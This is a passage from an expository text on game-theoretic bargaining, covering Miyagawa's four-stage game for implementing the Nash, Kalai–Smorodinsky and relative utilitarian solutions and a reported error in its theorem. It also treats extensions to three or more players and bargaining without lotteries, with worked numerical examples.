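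Howard's game has no such tie on the equilibrium path. When player 2 agrees to the opening, x and y are the same outcome and p is 1, so player 1's last choice makes no difference. But one step earlier, player 2 can hurt player 1 while losing little utility. Suppose player 1 opens by asking for a third and player 2 replies by offering a quarter with p = 0.866. Player 2's expected utility falls from 0.667 to 0.650, while player 1's falls from 0.577 to 0.433. A player 2 who is slightly annoyed or miscalculates might well do this.

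### One solution each

Miyagawa points out that Howard's and Moulin's games each implement a single solution. This is because of how each game uses its probability. In Howard's game, p determines both the chance that the game continues and how much of y player 1 can still hope to get. To raise that chance by one per cent, player 2 has to give player 1 one per cent more utility. Player 2 stops where doing so would reduce their own utility by one per cent, and that condition describes the Nash solution. In Moulin's auction, the same number determines what the proposer gives up and what the responder gains, whoever wins, so competition between the bidders makes their utilities equal.

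An arbitrator can adjust the games, but not by much. If Howard's game has to survive two draws with probability p each, and player 1's final lottery stays the same, player 2's expected utility is p² · u2(x), which is proportional to u1(x)² · u2(x). The breakdown game leads to the same product when player 1 makes two offers for every one by player 2, so player 1's share is 1/2 in both games. In Moulin's auction, the arbitrator could halve player 1's guarantee, so that player 1 gets half the winning bid after rejecting a proposal while player 2 still gets all of it. Both players would then bid about 0.828, and player 1's utility would be 0.414 and player 2's 0.828.

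These changes produce weighted versions of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but not the relative utilitarian solution. With the right weight, Howard's game would give player 1 a quarter of the unit in the running example, as the relative utilitarian solution does. But if player 1's utility were x to the power 0.9, the same weighted game would give player 1 a share of 0.375, while the relative utilitarian share is about 0.349. The right weight therefore depends on the partners' utilities, which the arbitrator does not know.

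## Miyagawa's four-stage game for a family of solutions

An arbitrator who uses Howard's or Moulin's game and then adopts a different idea of fairness needs a different game. With Miyagawa's game, the arbitrator only has to change one rule. An early version, from 1997, covered only the relative utilitarian solution. The 2002 article extends the design to every solution that maximizes a function W of the kind described at the start, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

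### The rules

Utility pairs with the same value of W form a curve. For the Nash solution, the pairs on a curve have the same product. For the relative utilitarian solution, they have the same sum, so the curve is a straight line. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the smaller utility in each pair is the same, so the curve is L-shaped.

The game has four stages. The players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

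1. Player 1 announces two guarantees, p1 for player 1 and p2 for player 2. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and together they must add up to at least 1.
2. Player 2 either agrees to this pair or replaces it with another pair on the same W-curve. If player 2 agrees, player 2 moves next. If player 2 replaces the pair, player 1 moves next.
3. The player whose turn it is names an outcome and chooses to quit or stay. Quitting ends the game, and the named outcome results with a probability equal to that player's guarantee. Otherwise the result is disagreement. If the player stays, the named outcome becomes a proposal.
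4. The other player accepts the proposal or names a different outcome, which then results with a probability equal to the second player's guarantee. Otherwise the result is disagreement.

W matters only in stage 2. Suppose the arbitrator wants the Nash solution and player 1 announces (0.5, 0.6). Player 2 may replace this pair with (0.4, 0.75) or (0.3, 1), because the product is 0.3 in each case. The arbitrator can check the products without knowing anything about the partners' preferences. Stages 3 and 4 are the two-move game of a proposal and a guarantee, except that the proposer also has a guarantee and can take it instead of proposing.

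### Five assumptions

Miyagawa's theorem covers the problems described at the start. In these problems, both players can gain from some agreement, and disagreement is the worst outcome for each. The frontier has no straight segments, and no two outcomes are equally good for both players. Each player's favourite outcome is worthless to the other, so a player who quits and names their own favourite leaves the other with nothing.

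The two partners meet all five conditions. If both were risk-neutral, the frontier would be a straight line and the theorem would not apply, but one risk-averse partner is enough to make the frontier curve. The theorem covers only two players, although Samejima (2005) extends it to more in *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*.

### Solving the game backwards

Stage 4 works like the reply in the two-move game, so a proposer who wants an agreement has to give the other player at least that player's guarantee.

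In stage 3, the player who moves can quit and get the value of their own guarantee. They should stay only if they can satisfy the other player and still keep at least that much, which depends on whether the pair of guarantees lies inside the set of reachable utility pairs, outside it, or on its frontier.

The pair (0.5, 0.6) lies inside the frontier, because player 2 can have a utility of up to 0.75 when player 1 has 0.5. The player who moves takes all the surplus left after both guarantees. Player 1 would offer player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4, which gives player 1 a utility of 0.632. Player 2 would offer player 1 a share of 0.25 and keep 0.75.

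The pair (0.9, 0.5) is not feasible. Player 1 needs 0.81 of the unit for a utility of 0.9, which leaves 0.19 for player 2, too little for a utility of 0.5. No proposal can satisfy both players, so the player who moves quits and the other gets nothing.

On the frontier, for example at (0.6, 0.64), the player who moves is indifferent between quitting and making the best proposal that the other player would accept. The other player strongly prefers the proposal, which gives them their full guarantee, whereas quitting leaves them with nothing.

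| Guarantees (p1, p2) | Position | Utilities if player 1 moves | Utilities if player 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | Inside | (0.632, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.75) |
| (0.6, 0.64) | On the frontier | (0.6, 0.64), or (0.6, 0) after quitting | (0.6, 0.64), or (0, 0.64) after quitting |
| (0.9, 0.5) | Outside | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

In stage 2, player 2 chooses a point on the curve that player 1 has set. If player 2 replaces the pair, player 1 moves next, giving player 2 exactly the new guarantee if the new pair is reachable and quitting otherwise. Player 2 therefore wants the highest reachable guarantee on the curve, which lies where the curve crosses the frontier on the side that favours player 2.

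In stage 1, player 1 in effect picks a curve, foreseeing that player 2 will then pick the crossing point that is worse for player 1. On a low curve, this point gives player 1 very little. As the curve rises, the point moves along the frontier in player 1's favour until the curve touches the frontier at a single point. This is the reachable point with the highest W, so it is the outcome the arbitrator wants. No point on a higher curve is reachable.

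Player 1 thus maximizes W without caring about it.

### Three openings in the Nash version

Suppose player 1 opens with the utilities of the Nash solution, which are about 0.577 for player 1 and 0.667 for player 2. Their product is 0.385, higher than that of any other reachable pair. If player 2 replaces the pair with, say, (0.5, 0.77), player 1 quits and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 therefore agrees, moves next, and proposes a third of the unit for player 1. This is worth exactly player 1's guarantee, and player 1 accepts.

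A greedier player 1 might open with (0.9, 0.5). The product is now 0.45, so no pair on the curve is reachable. If player 2 replaces the pair, player 1 quits and takes a chance of the whole unit. Player 2 does better by agreeing, which gives player 2 the next move, and then quitting. Player 2 then gets a 0.5 chance of the whole unit, and player 1 gets nothing.

Suppose player 1 instead opens timidly with (0.5, 0.6), which has a product of 0.3. The table shows some of player 2's possible replies.

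| Player 2's reply | Next mover | What the next mover does | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to (0.5, 0.6) | Player 2 | Proposes 0.25 for player 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| (0.375, 0.8) | Player 1 | Proposes 0.2 for player 1 | 0.447 | 0.800 |
| (0.35, 0.857) | Player 1 | Proposes 0.143 for player 1 | 0.378 | 0.857 |
| (0.339, 0.885) | Player 1 | Proposes 0.115 for player 1 | 0.339 | 0.885 |
| (0.3, 1) | Player 1 | Quits | 0.300 | 0 |

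Player 2 does best by raising their own guarantee to 0.885, the most the frontier allows, which leaves player 1 with a utility of 0.339. The seemingly moderate opening gave player 2 a curve with a wide range of choices.

The outcome of the Nash version also changes with the players' preferences. If player 1's utility is the fourth root of x, player 1 opens with (0.669, 0.8) and gets a fifth of the unit. If player 1's utility is x, player 1 opens with (0.5, 0.5) and gets half. The Nash solution prescribes the same shares.

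### Changing the solution

To implement a different solution, the arbitrator changes the curve that player 2 has to stay on. The same opening can then lead to a very different utility for player 1, as the table shows.

| Player 1's opening | Nash version | Kalai–Smorodinsky version | Relative utilitarian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.339 | 0.500 | 0.113 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.453 | 0.600 | 0.276 |
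| (0.9, 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| The solution's own utilities | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.500 |

In the Kalai–Smorodinsky version, only the smaller guarantee matters. The openings (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) therefore both lead player 2 to settle on utilities of 0.5 and 0.75. Player 1 in effect names a minimum for both players, and the best minimum to name is 0.618. Both players also bid 0.618 in Moulin's auction, but Miyagawa's game does not require simultaneous bids.

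With the same rules, the relative utilitarian version gives player 1 the relative utilitarian share in both of the following cases, which no weighted version of Howard's game could do. If player 1's utility is √x, player 1 opens with (0.5, 0.75) and gets a quarter of the unit. If player 1's utility is x to the power 0.9, player 1 opens with about (0.387, 0.651) and gets a share of 0.349.

### Why agreeing gives player 2 the next move

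If player 1 always moved in stage 3, even after player 2 agreed, player 1 could open with (1, 1). This is the only pair on its curve with both numbers between 0 and 1, so player 2 would have to agree. Player 1 would then quit with a guarantee of 1 and take the whole unit.

Under Miyagawa's rules, the same opening goes very badly for player 1. Player 2 agrees, gets the next move, and quits with a guarantee of 1. When player 1 exaggerates their own claim, they also raise what player 2 can take, because the curve has to rise.

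The rule that player 1 moves next after a counter-proposal is just as important. If player 2 moved next instead, player 2 could propose the pair at the top of the curve and then quit. In the Nash version, player 2 could answer the opening (0.577, 0.667) with (0.385, 1) and take everything. Because player 1 moves next, player 2 has to leave player 1 a reason not to quit.

Miyagawa describes the chance to move in stage 3 as a reward for agreeing, because the mover keeps whatever is left over after both guarantees. Nothing is left over on the equilibrium path, but the reward matters after other openings, and it protects player 2 against greedy ones.

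### Ties

When player 1 opens with the Nash utilities and player 2 agrees, the guarantees lie exactly on the frontier. Player 2 is then indifferent between proposing a third of the unit for player 1 and quitting with a two-thirds chance of the whole unit, but the theorem holds only if player 2 proposes.

The reason is similar to that in the ultimatum game, where the responder has to accept a share of zero. If player 2 would quit, player 1 would want to open slightly lower, so that player 2 strictly prefers to counter. Player 1 does better the closer the opening is to the Nash utilities, but there is no closest opening. Unless some other point on the curve were a best choice, player 1 would have none, and the plans would not form an equilibrium. Miyagawa completes the proof by describing an equilibrium in which indifferent players always choose agreement.

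Miyagawa acknowledges in a note that a player may have no best response if later ties are broken unfavorably, and calls this "certainly not desirable". Every subgame still has an equilibrium, Miyagawa adds. That is enough for the theorem, but it doesn't settle what player 1 should do if player 2 might quit when indifferent.

Playing safe sharply reduces player 1's share. If player 1 lowers both guarantees by 0.01, to (0.567, 0.657), player 2 counters with (0.491, 0.759), and player 1's share falls from 0.333 to 0.241. Lowering them by only 0.001 still reduces it to about 0.30. Near the point where they touch, the curve and the frontier run almost parallel, so a tiny drop in the curve moves the crossing point a long way. In Moulin's auction, player 1 can break a similar tie by giving up about 0.01 in utility.

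Asking for slightly too much is worse.

| Opening | Product | Player 2's response | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.350 | Counters with (0.429, 0.816) | 0.429 | 0.816 |
| (0.567, 0.657) | 0.373 | Counters with (0.491, 0.759) | 0.491 | 0.759 |
| (0.59, 0.667) | 0.394 | Agrees and quits | 0 | 0.667 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0.360 | Agrees and quits | 0 | 0.900 |

With (0.59, 0.667), player 1 overstates their guarantee by about 0.013 and gets nothing. Player 2 gains only 0.015 by quitting instead of proposing a division that gives player 1 a utility of 0.59. The last opening in the table is too generous. Its curve crosses the frontier, but player 2 could get at most 0.795 by countering, so player 2 does better to agree and quit with the 0.9 that player 1 has offered. Player 1 therefore has to know both utility functions quite precisely. Mistakes matter less in Howard's game, where asking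 for half the unit instead of a third lowers player 1's expected utility only from 0.577 to 0.471.

Player 1 can also reach the Nash solution by a route in which player 1 breaks the tie. Suppose player 1 opens with (1, 0.385), a pair on the same curve as the Nash utilities. Player 2 can agree and quit, which is worth 0.385 to player 2, or counter with (0.577, 0.667). After the counter, player 1 is indifferent between quitting and proposing the Nash division. If player 2 expects player 1 to propose it, player 2 counters, and the outcome is again the Nash solution.

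Miyagawa's theorem covers only equilibria in pure strategies, in which no player decides at random, because its definition of implementation counts no others. Suppose player 1 opens with (1, 0.385) and plans to answer the counter by proposing the Nash division with probability 0.8 and quitting with probability 0.2. Player 2 then expects 0.8 × 0.667, or about 0.533, from countering, which is more than 0.385. Player 1 gets 0.577 whether it proposes the Nash division or quits, and cannot do better with any other opening. These plans are a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but one time in five the players do not reach the Nash division, and player 2 gets nothing. Moulin's auction has no such equilibria, because each player can secure 0.618 whatever the other does.

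Player 1 gains nothing by quitting after the counter, so an arbitrator might reasonably ignore this case, but only goodwill towards player 2 would give player 1 a reason not to quit.

### An error in the theorem

Miyagawa's Theorem 1 states that the game implements the solution for every W that is continuous, increasing and quasi-concave. In a comment with the same title as Miyagawa's article, Hagiwara (2020) identified an error in this theorem and constructed two new game forms that achieve Miyagawa's aim.

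A calculation from the published rules shows that the theorem does not hold for every such W. Suppose the arbitrator gives player 2's gains twice the weight of player 1's, so that W = u1 + 2u2. This objective is plausible, since Peitler characterizes a weighted version of the relative utilitarian solution and notes that the weights can represent differences in bargaining power.

In the running example, the arbitrator wants to maximize √x + 2(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/16. Player 1 should get a utility of 0.25 and player 2 should get 0.9375.

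Player 1 can do much better by opening with (1, 0), which the rules allow because the two guarantees add up to 1. The pair has a score of 1, and player 2 must choose a pair with the same score, so u1 + 2u2 = 1. If player 2 agrees to (1, 0), player 2 has a guarantee of 0, can satisfy player 1 only by giving up the whole unit, and gets nothing. If player 2 counters with (0.5, 0.25), player 1 offers player 2 a quarter of the unit and keeps the rest. The highest guarantee player 2 can claim is 1/2, with (0, 0.5). Player 1 then offers half the unit and player 2 accepts.

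Player 1 ends up with 1/2 instead of 1/16. No other opening is better for player 1, and the result does not depend on ties. In the last step, player 1 gets a utility of 0.707 by proposing and would get nothing by quitting.

The proof mishandles the boundary of the reachable set. It assumes that player 2's best point on the curve lies on the frontier, where the player who moves next is indifferent between quitting and proposing. But the boundary also includes the vertical axis, where player 1's utility is 0 and player 2's can be anything from 0 to 1. In this case, the curve meets the axis at (0, 0.5) before it reaches the frontier. Player 2 cannot raise their own guarantee by lowering player 1's any further, so player 1 keeps all the remaining gains.

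The distortion grows with player 2's weight.

| Weight on u2 | Player 1's share under the solution | Player 1's share in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1.2 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| 1.5 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.750 |

The more the arbitrator wants to favour player 2, the more player 1 gets. With the partners' preferences, the game starts to fail at a weight of about 1.21. Below that, player 1 does better by opening with the solution's own utilities. But an arbitrator needs rules that work for all preferences, and for every weight above 1 there are preferences for which the game fails. With a weight of 1.1, for example, it fails if player 1's utility is the tenth root of x. The solution then gives player 1 a share of 0.070, but player 1 can secure 0.091 by opening with (1, 0).

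### Why the three main solutions are safe

The requirement that player 1's guarantees add up to at least 1 prevents this failure when W treats the players symmetrically. Without it, the relative utilitarian version would fail too, because player 1 could open with (0.2, 0), limit player 2 to a guarantee of 0.2, and keep four fifths of the unit.

The requirement puts every opening on or above the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Since W is quasi-concave, no point on that line scores less than both ends. If W is symmetric, the two ends have the same score, so every opening scores at least as much as (0, 1). Player 2 can then move up the curve to the frontier, because the curve cannot end on the vertical axis below (0, 1). If all points on the axis have the same score, as with the Nash product, player 2 can move up the axis to (0, 1), where the frontier ends.

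The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions all maximize a symmetric W, so this failure does not affect them. It also does not affect some asymmetric solutions. For example, a weighted Nash product such as u1 · u2² is 0 at both ends of the line, and the same argument applies. The problem arises only if W is higher at player 2's favourite outcome than at player 1's. For example, W = u1 + 2u2 is 2 at player 2's favourite outcome and 1 at player 1's.

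An arbitrator with such a W can prevent the failure by letting player 2 open and player 1 respond. The requirement on the opening then protects player 1, who needs the curve to reach the frontier at the other end. If player 2 opens with (0.25, 0.9375), player 1 agrees because no reachable pair on the curve is better for him, and they divide the unit as the solution prescribes.

The arbitrator could also keep the order of moves and require player 1's opening to score at least as much as (0, 1). For W = u1 + 2u2, this means that p1 + 2p2 must be at least 2, which rules out the opening (1, 0) but allows the solution's own utilities, which score 2.125. The best reachable pair always meets the requirement, since (0, 1) is itself reachable. The drawback is that the first stage, like the second, would then depend on W.

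## More than two players, and several best outcomes

Suppose the firm has a third partner, player 3, who is risk-neutral like player 2. Player 1's utility is √x, and the utilities of players 2 and 3 equal their shares, y and z. Disagreement still leaves everyone with nothing.

| Solution | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Player 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.172 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
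| Relative utilitarian | 0.250 | any part of the remaining 0.750 | the rest |

The last row looks different because the sum of the utilities, √x + y + z, equals √x + 1 − x. It depends only on player 1's share, so every way of splitting the other three quarters between players 2 and 3 is equally good. The arbitrator now has to deal with proposals that need more than one person's approval and solutions that may allow many outcomes instead of one.

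### Answering in turn

Suppose player 1 makes a proposal, and players 2 and 3 hold guarantees of 0.4 and 0.3. To satisfy both, player 1 can keep only 0.3 of the unit, for a utility of 0.548.

The two responders have to answer one after the other. Suppose player 1 makes generous offers of 0.5 to player 2 and 0.4 to player 3, the responders answer simultaneously, and the arbitrator honours player 2's rejection if both reject. Both rejecting is then an equilibrium. If player 2 accepted, player 3 would still reject and take the guarantee, leaving player 2 with nothing. Player 3 gets nothing whether they accept or reject, because player 2 rejects. If player 3 answers second, this equilibrium disappears. Once player 2 has accepted, player 3 accepts too, since 0.4 is more than the guaranteed 0.3. Player 2 foresees this and accepts.

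The order in which players 2 and 3 answer also matters when a proposal is bad for only one of them. If player 1 offers 0.5 to player 2 and 0.2 to player 3, player 3 will reject, because the guarantee of 0.3 is better. If player 2 answers first, player 2 would like to accept but knows that player 3 will reject, and so rejects first and takes the guarantee of 0.4. If player 3 answers first, player 3 takes the guarantee of 0.3 and player 2 gets nothing.

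Moulin's auction extends to any number of players, who bid simultaneously once and then decide in sequence whether to accept or reject. In the example, all three bid 0.414. If the winning bid were 0.3, player 1 could keep a utility of 0.632 by proposing, and player 2 could keep 0.61, so everyone wants to bid higher. Above 0.414, no division satisfies everybody.

With two players, a losing bidder could always collect the winning bid, but with three this is true only if nobody else rejects first. If an arbitrator copied the two-player rules and let the losers answer in a fixed order, beginning with player 1, the game would have an unwanted equilibrium. Suppose players 2 and 3 both bid 0.9. Whoever wins cannot satisfy both of the others, so player 1 rejects and gets a 0.9 chance of the whole unit. If player 2 bids less, player 3 wins and player 1 still rejects first. Neither player 2 nor player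 3 can prevent this by changing only their own bid, so these bids form an equilibrium. Goel and Krishnaswamy warn of the same problem in a note on their own design, and they make the players bid in turn.

### Twice round the table

Samejima extended Miyagawa's four-stage design to any number of players. As Goel and Krishnaswamy describe it, the players take turns in two passes. In the first pass, each player proposes an outcome and a bid, which is a list of utilities promised to everyone. The arbitrator ranks the bids by W, and the highest bid wins. In the second pass, each player accepts the winner's outcome or rejects it for a guarantee equal to the promised utility. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of players.

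The test must also apply to the winner, because otherwise every bidder would claim a utility of 1 for themselves. With two players, the arbitrator would then compare only the promises to the other player, whatever W was. The mechanism would be Moulin's auction, which would give the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution even if the arbitrator wanted the Nash solution.

### When equal shares waste something

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient with three or more players. In an example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, the best compromise gives three players utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The other efficient options are each player's favourite, which leaves the others with nothing, and lotteries among all of these. Equalizing utilities as far as possible gives everyone 0.6, although player 3 could get 0.7 without reducing the others' utilities. No solution for three or more players is always efficient,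 symmetric and monotonic.

The lexicographic maxmin solution avoids the waste. It first makes the worst-off player as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on, which gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). With two players it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Ranking the bids in the same lexicographic way does not implement the solution. Suppose player 2 promises (0.6, 1, 0.65), where the 1 is a false claim about player 2's own utility, and proposes an outcome worth (0.6, 0.6, 0.65). Player 1 accepts because the outcome gives the promised 0.6. Player 3 could have had 0.7 but cannot profitably outbid player 2. Even if player 3 also claims a utility of 1, the promises to the other two must beat 0.6 and 0.65. No available outcome can deliver such promises, so somebody would reject.

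Checking player 2's claim would not remove this equilibrium either. To beat an honest bid of (0.6, 0.6, 0.65), player 3 must promise players 1 and 2 0.6 each. They can't both get more than that, so they are indifferent and may reject. If the arbitrator ranked bids by a sum or a product, a challenger could lower every promise slightly and still win, but under a lexicographic ranking, a challenger who lowers the smallest promise by any amount loses.

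Goel and Krishnaswamy therefore start with a smaller problem, a choice between only two outcomes. A player objects to an outcome if they prefer the other one, and the rule picks the outcome whose worst-off objector gets more. Suppose the choice is between the maxmin solution, worth (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), and a lottery worth (0.7, 0.45, 0.525). Player 1 objects to the maxmin solution and gets 0.6 under it. Players 2 and 3 object to the lottery, and the worse off of them gets 0.45 under it. The rule therefore picks the maxmin solution.

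The maxmin solution beats every alternative in this comparison. If some other outcome did at least as well, a coin toss between the two would raise the lowest utility among the players who care which one results and leave the others unaffected. The maxmin solution would then not be the best available, which contradicts its definition.

Their Knockout mechanism turns this comparison into a game.

1. Each player in turn says which of the two outcomes they support.
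2. Each player in turn bids a list of promised utilities. The lexicographically highest bid wins, and its owner's choice becomes the proposal.
3. The others answer in order, starting with the player who has the smallest promise. A player with a promise below 1 can reject and take a guarantee of that size.
4. A player with a promise of exactly 1 can also reject, but this only expels the winner, and the remaining players start again.

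In the example, player 2 supports the maxmin solution and bids (0.6, 1, 1). Player 1 accepts because the outcome gives player 1 exactly the 0.6 promised. To outbid player 2 in support of the lottery, player 1 would have to promise players 2 and 3 at least 0.6 each. The lottery gives them less, so one of them would reject it and leave player 1 with nothing. The fourth rule is needed because an honest bidder promises 1 to everybody who supports the same outcome. Without the rule, player 3 could reject the outcome that players 2 and 3 both support and take everything.

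In the full game, each player first names an outcome. With four players, they then play the Knockout mechanism once to decide which two of the four outcomes to keep, and again to choose between those two. The players can work out the second choice before they make the first, so the tree works like a knockout tournament in reverse. Since the maxmin solution beats every other outcome, any player can secure it by naming it. Every player therefore gets at least their maxmin utility in equilibrium, and only the maxmin solution gives everyone that much.

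The game's rules are long, describing on the order of n² log n rounds for n players, although well-informed players finish in about log n steps. The game also does not protect against coalitions. Like Moulin's auction, it relies on each player's favourite outcome being worthless to the others, and Goel and Krishnaswamy suspect that only the Nash solution can be implemented without this condition.

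### Should an arbitrator ever want a coin toss?

Relative utilitarianism easily produces ties, as it did for the three partners, and Peitler argues that an arbitrator should accept them. Suppose two people claim an item that cannot be divided. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend tossing a coin for it. An arbitrator who maximizes expected utility values the toss at the average of the values of the two possible awards, and so never strictly prefers the toss to both awards.

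Peitler turns this into two axioms. An outcome that is among the best without lotteries must remain among the best when lotteries are allowed. If two outcomes are both best, every lottery between them must also be best. The remaining axioms are efficiency, equal treatment in symmetric problems, independence of the utility scale, and a weakened form of Nash's condition on discarded options, which applies only if each player's best possible utility stays the same. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all six axioms.

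The proof for two players resembles Nash's. In the original example with two partners, the largest possible sum of utilities is 1.25. The proof compares this example with a problem that has just five options, worth (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). Efficiency and symmetry require the solution to pick both of the last two. If lotteries become available, both must remain best, and so must every lottery between them. These lotteries fill the line u1 + u2 = 1.25 between the two options. The utility pairs the partners can reach lie on or below this line and touch it at (0.5, 0.75). Discarding the extra options leaves both players' best possible utilities at 1, so (0.5, 0.75) is the solution to the partners' problem. The Nash solution breaks the first axiom in the five-option problem, because it picks the same two options without lotteries but only the coin toss between them, worth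 (0.625, 0.625), when lotteries are available.

Many people still feel a coin toss is the fair way to award an item, and Peitler offers three explanations. People may care about being treated alike in public, in which case a public toss is a better outcome for them and not only a lottery. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, which the axioms permit. Finally, it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite, but the theory assumes the arbitrator is unbiased.

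To set these reasons aside, Peitler imagines a toss that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise awards it by a fair lottery. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions recommend the toss for any c below 1, even when it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the item and gives each person only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting it. This is a strong objection to those two solutions. It is weaker as an argument that equal chances have no value, since someone could accept a small risk of destroying the item to make the chances equal and refuse a large one. The issue is also less pressing when dividing money. In the two partners' problem, all three solutions recommend a division without a lottery.

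### Putting the boldest claim to the test

Peitler's game must handle ties for the best outcome and any number of players. Each player simultaneously proposes an outcome and claims how much utility it gives every player. All claimed utilities must be above zero.

1. If all the proposals are identical, the outcome they name results.
2. If there are exactly two different proposals and their claims add up to the same total, the result is disagreement.
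3. If there are exactly two different proposals and one has a higher total, that one goes to a vote. The players who made the other proposal answer first. Anyone who rejects gets a guarantee equal to the claim about their own utility.
4. If there are three or more different proposals, the one with the highest total below the number of players wins without a vote.

Suppose all three partners propose to give player 1 a quarter, player 2 a half and player 3 a quarter, with the true utilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) as the claims. The claims total 1.25, the highest total an honest proposal can have. Player 3 would prefer to swap shares with player 2, but cannot make this happen alone.

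| What player 3 proposes instead | Total | What follows | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap, with true claims (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | Equal totals, so disagreement | 0 |
| The swap, with claims (0.5, 0.26, 0.5) | 1.26 | Player 1 or player 2 rejects | 0 |
| The swap, with claims (0.5, 0.25, 0.51) | 1.26 | Player 3 would reject at the end, so an earlier player rejects first | 0 |
| Anything with a total below 1.25 | Lower | The original proposal goes to a vote and passes | 0.25 |

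A worse outcome cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose all three players propose equal thirds with true claims, which total 1.244. Player 2 can instead propose a quarter for player 1 and 0.375 for each of the others, and claim utilities of (0.499, 0.374, 0.374). These total 1.247, which is higher, so this proposal goes to a vote. Everybody's utility would be slightly higher than player 2 claimed, so everybody accepts, and player 2 gets 0.375 instead of a third.

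The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the best outcomes that leave every player better off than disagreement. For the three partners, these are all the divisions that give player 1 a quarter and each of the other two a positive share. The game does not help players 2 and 3 choose among these divisions. Each wants the larger part, they propose simultaneously, and if their honest proposals differ, the result is disagreement. Peitler acknowledges that the players have to coordinate.

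There must also be at least one best outcome that is good for everyone. No such outcome exists when an arbitrator awards one item without lotteries. If lotteries are available, the game works, but all its equilibrium outcomes are lotteries. The arbitrator in Peitler's theory does not prefer these to a direct award, and cannot obtain one from the game.

The fourth rule resembles the integer device and is open to the same objection. There is no highest number below 3, so with three players somebody can always outbid the others, and no equilibrium involves three different proposals. Peitler models this rule on Moore and Repullo's design. Two players cannot make three different proposals, so the rule matters only in larger groups.

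Such devices are easier to use in larger groups, because the arbitrator cannot tell who is lying when two players contradict each other, but if all players but one agree, the one who disagrees is obvious. *Implementation of the ordinal Shapley value* (Samejima 2017) uses this in a game for three or more traders. A lone dissenter can start one of several tests of the report that the others agree on. If the traders disagree more widely, whoever names the largest integer z receives z units of every good from each of the others.

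### Why full implementation fails

Peitler's game leaves out any best outcome in which a player gets nothing. Peitler proves that with two players, no game form can include these outcomes if it has to work for every possible bargaining problem.

When two risk-neutral players divide a dollar, their utilities always add up to 1, so every efficient split is a best outcome, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). A game form that fully implemented the solution would need an equilibrium for each efficient split, including one, A, that gives player 1 everything and another, B, that gives player 2 everything.

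In A, player 2 gets nothing and cannot gain by changing plans, so no plan gives player 2 anything against player 1's plan from A. Likewise, no plan gives player 1 anything against player 2's plan from B. If player 1 follows the plan from A and player 2 the plan from B, both get nothing and neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium.

This pair of plans may not be subgame-perfect, because the plans may not be best responses to each other after a deviation. We therefore keep the moves made when both plans are followed, and change only what happens after a player departs from them. If player 2 departs, both players continue as in A. Player 2 could have reached this point alone against player 1's plan from A, and so gets nothing there. If player 1 departs, both continue as in B, and player 1 gets nothing. If they move simultaneously and both depart, they continue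 with any equilibrium of the remaining game. Every continuation is then an equilibrium, and neither player gains by departing alone. The game therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs (0, 0), which is not a best outcome.

The argument applies not only to relative utilitarianism but to any solution that, in some problem, allows either player to take everything but does not allow disagreement. It does not apply to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which give each player half of the dollar. Miyagawa avoided the difficulty by assuming that the frontier has no straight segments. Peitler considers dividing a dollar too basic a case to exclude, and gives up the two extreme splits instead. Requiring claims above zero removes these splits from Peitler's game, because a player who would get nothing can then always reject and have some chance of getting everything.

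### Bargaining without lotteries

Ties also arise when the parties cannot settle on a lottery. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, give two reasons for excluding lotteries. First, people end up with the result of a lottery, not the lottery itself, so allowing lotteries means judging the fairness of opportunities and ignoring results. Their example is two free people tossing a coin to decide which becomes the other's slave. Second, without a binding contract, the loser will refuse to comply. The second reason does not apply when an arbitrator enforces outcomes, but the first still does.

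Suppose the partners have two offers for the firm, one worth (1, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 1), and may also settle for less than either. Both offers have a Nash product of 0.4, so the Nash solution does not choose between them. Conley and Wilkie propose the Nash extension. The arbitrator first finds the Nash solution as if lotteries were available, here (0.7, 0.7), and then moves from the disagreement point towards it as far as the actual options allow, which leads to (0.4, 0.4). No option is better for both players, but either offer would raise one player's utility by 0.6 without lowering the other's.

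*Characterization and implementation of Nash bargaining solutions with non-convexity* shows that exactly two single-valued solutions satisfy Nash's axioms on a wide class of two-player problems. One always resolves ties in favour of player 1 and the other in favour of player 2, so in the example they pick (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). *Implementation of Nash bargaining solutions with non-convexity* (2019) presents a sequential game in which these two solutions give the only subgame-perfect payoffs. An arbitrator with two such offers can therefore either treat the players equally and accept an inefficient outcome, or choose an efficient outcome that favours one player.

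The game for the even-handed rule appears in Conley and Wilkie (1994), *Implementing the nash extension bargaining solution for non-convex problems*. According to Miyagawa, it resembles the alternating-offers game with a risk of breakdown and, like that game, implements its solution only approximately. *Bargaining with Non-convexities* shows that agreement in games of this type need not be delayed when there are no lotteries, because the standard bargaining game for several players still has equilibria in which each player always makes the same offer and the first offer is accepted. Even so, plans that involve chance can make everyone better off in non-convex problems.

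## Offering sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes

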